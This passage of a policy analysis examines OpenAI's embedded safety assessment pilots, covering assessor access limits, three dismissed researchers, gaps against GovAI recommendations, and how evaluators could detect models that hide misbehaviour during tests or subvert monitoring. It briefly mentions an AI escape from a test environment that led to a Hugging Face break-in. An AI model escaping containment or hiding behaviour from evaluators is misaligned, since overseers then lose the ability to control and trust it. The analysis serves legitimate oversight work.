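Many safety researchers consider the programme far weaker than Altman's promise, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. She said interviews matter because employees "help you find your blind spots". If an employee without prior approval contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Von Arx also pointed out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work.

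OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list, and can request official statements about things they learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

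The lack of standards is a weak defence, because Altman had set a standard by promising employee-like access. Transluce says its own access is not comparable to what he promised. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI presented the programme as meeting its commitments under a separate agreement, the White House Accord, and did not mention Altman's promise. He still welcomes the pilots, because OpenAI chose to run them and the partners are credible.

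There are real reasons to limit evaluators' access to Slack. Charnock and colleagues point out that internal messages mix safety matters with personal information and business strategy, and that employees might move sensitive discussions elsewhere if they knew evaluators were reading. OpenAI could start by opening only the channels its safety teams use. The risk of leaks to competitors is a weaker objection, because OpenAI's rules include cooling-off periods, which generally delay an evaluator's move to a competitor. With strong restrictions like these, an evaluator could pose less risk than an employee who is free to join a rival.

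A new dispute became public on December 4, when Apollo said that OpenAI had narrowed its pilot, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Apollo might now be unable to determine whether OpenAI's models can act against users or whether safeguards would catch them. Researchers at Nightingale also thought Apollo might reach no definitive finding. The public at least learned of the problem early, because Apollo had insisted on the right to explain its conditions publicly.

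### Three dismissed researchers

The restrictions on contact with employees are especially sensitive because of a dispute that began a few weeks earlier. On October 1, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), they were dismissed for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI.

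*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) describes an open letter of October 8 in which the three denied leaking concerns to The Information about monitoring OpenAI's Astra model and denied any foul play in their dealings with METR. They said the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak up. They also feared that OpenAI would use the affair to end its work with METR or give outside auditors much narrower access.

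Korbak said OpenAI told him, verbally but not in writing, that it had fired him because of how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said OpenAI's reason for firing her was that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her that access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked.

OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures and committed a "significant breach of trust". It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, with several clear violations of its policies. It denied dismissing them for raising safety concerns, and did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

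Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI has not published the specific violations and the accounts of what it told the researchers come from the researchers themselves. OpenAI announced its new agreement with METR less than six weeks after the letter, so it did not end the relationship as feared, but the fear of narrower access looks more justified.

Whatever happened, the dispute could make embedded assessments less effective. Employees who don't know which conversations might get them fired will probably tell assessors less. OpenAI could reduce this risk by publishing rules on what its staff may discuss with assessors. Clear rules would also help the company show that a future dismissal was fair.

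### How the terms compare with GovAI's recommendations

Charnock and colleagues divide the design of an embedded assessment into seven questions. The table compares their recommendations with OpenAI's terms.

| Question | GovAI's recommendation | OpenAI's pilots |
|---|---|---|
| What do evaluators examine? | At least the monitoring of internal agents, agents' security controls and permissions, and alignment | Mainly alignment and monitoring |
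| How do they gather information? | From systems, staff and documents, with access equal to that of senior internal staff | From selected models and records; OpenAI decides on Transluce's further requests |
| How long do they stay? | Continuously | Six weeks for Transluce, four months for Apollo |
| When do assessments take place? | If not continuously, at regular intervals and after serious incidents or major changes | As a first phase; Transluce and OpenAI intend a fuller assessment in early 2027 |
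| What terms apply? | Advance agreement on access, security, independence and legal protection | Advance agreement, with OpenAI approving Transluce's staff |
| What do they publish? | Detailed reports at least every quarter, with narrow redactions | Two reports from Apollo and one from Transluce, with potentially broad redactions |
| Who hears about serious concerns? | A senior safety employee, then the board or another oversight body | OpenAI's executives and the Safety and Security Committee |

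OpenAI comes closest on escalation. The most worrying gap is that none of the four assessments focuses on the security controls around agents, which failed in the Hugging Face incident. Charnock and colleagues know of no embedded assessment of such controls anywhere, and they expect developers to be reluctant to allow one because the details could help attackers. OpenAI therefore isn't behind its competitors here, but the incident gives it more reason than most to be the first to allow one.

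Short visits also leave long gaps in which a company can change its models, monitoring and permissions. Charnock and colleagues think continuous assessment is probably already justified. They acknowledge that evaluators who stay a long time may become less independent, and suggest that the evaluators' colleagues outside the company review the findings.

Bank regulators already work this way. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a US regulator, keeps examiners permanently on site at the banks it supervises that have more than $500 billion in assets. Certain senior examiners must wait a year before they can work for a bank they supervised. The law entitles examiners to inspect a bank's affairs, so the bank can't narrow the examination halfway through, as Apollo says OpenAI did.

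Transluce and Apollo depend on publication much more than bank examiners do. Examiners mostly keep their reports confidential, but the regulator can order a bank to fix what they find. Transluce and Apollo can't order OpenAI to do anything, so the confidentiality of bank examinations is weak support for OpenAI's restrictions.

A second set of criteria comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, which publishes standards for outside evaluations. More than 100 people, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, signed its letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Transluce's chief executive and a METR employee also signed, so some signatories were asking for conditions that would help their own organisations.

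OpenAI clearly meets the condition that a company should embed several organisations with different expertise, and partly meets the condition that they should be independent. Transluce is unpaid and controls its own report. Goodfire's position is less clear, because the letter rules out evaluators with other significant commercial business with the company. Mowshowitz relays a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire turned it down. The refusal supports Goodfire's independence, though it is still awkward for Goodfire to assess a possible buyer.

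The letter would allow only time-limited redactions that protect critical interests such as intellectual property, privacy and security, while Transluce's terms allow broader ones. The letter also asks companies to protect evaluators from retaliation, including lawsuits, and to make sure evaluators' funding continues after an unflattering report. Transluce's published terms mention no such protection. The letter's last condition, which OpenAI does not meet, is access equivalent to that of a company's highly privileged employees, including candid one-on-one conversations with relevant staff.

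### Turning access into evidence

The public learns nothing from the mere fact that evaluators work inside OpenAI. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes this point in its title and raises the question of how to ensure that the results of such access are useful. Their usefulness depends heavily on what the evaluators can publish.

If Apollo reported only that it had read transcripts of OpenAI's internal agents and found no subversion, readers could conclude very little. If it added that it had chosen 3,000 transcripts at random and would have recognised any subversion in them, readers could use the same rule as for repeated queries to calculate that the true rate is probably below 0.1% (3/3,000). There could still be up to 1,000 cases in a million transcripts. The calculation would not work if OpenAI had selected the transcripts.

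A useful report therefore has to explain how the evaluators chose their samples, which models they tested and how likely their methods were to catch a problem. Charnock and colleagues also want evaluators to publish their supporting evidence, their main uncertainties and any recommendations the company has not yet addressed. The company should then publish a plan for responding and report on its progress.

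Readers also need to know what the evaluators asked for and did not get. Transluce has promised to publish which requests OpenAI approved or declined and how this affected its conclusions. This is one of the best features of the pilots, because readers can learn from a refusal even when the evidence stays secret. But a list of refusals can't replace that evidence. If OpenAI redacted the sample sizes and failure rates, readers would again have to trust the evaluator's judgement.

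### Which failures embedded assessors could catch

The pilots are best suited to finding behaviour that a model hides during tests and failures that occur during training or internal deployment. Apollo and METR can compare checkpoints and look for misbehaviour that disappears before release, while Goodfire can examine a model's internals for signs that don't appear in its written reasoning. But the assessors could still miss another escape like the one that led to the Hugging Face break-in, because they are not focusing on the security of test environments. Transluce could not publish what it learned about an internal-only model.

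Transluce is well placed to notice omitted tests, since it will review the scope and quality of OpenAI's alignment evaluations. It could also expose false or selective claims by comparing internal results with system cards, if OpenAI shows it the relevant results and lets it publish any discrepancies. Assessors with access to checkpoints could in principle check whether OpenAI released the model it had tested, but none of the four is focusing mainly on this question.

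The pilots are less likely to expose poor company practice. Monitoring records may show that staff ignored an alert, but the reason is more likely to come up in a Slack thread or a conversation with someone who is not on the approved list. The pilots also concentrate on how models behave rather than what they can do, so a dangerous ability in biology could go unnoticed unless testers such as SecureBio found it. Harm to ordinary users is mostly outside the pilots' scope because OpenAI has directed the first assessments at training and internal use.
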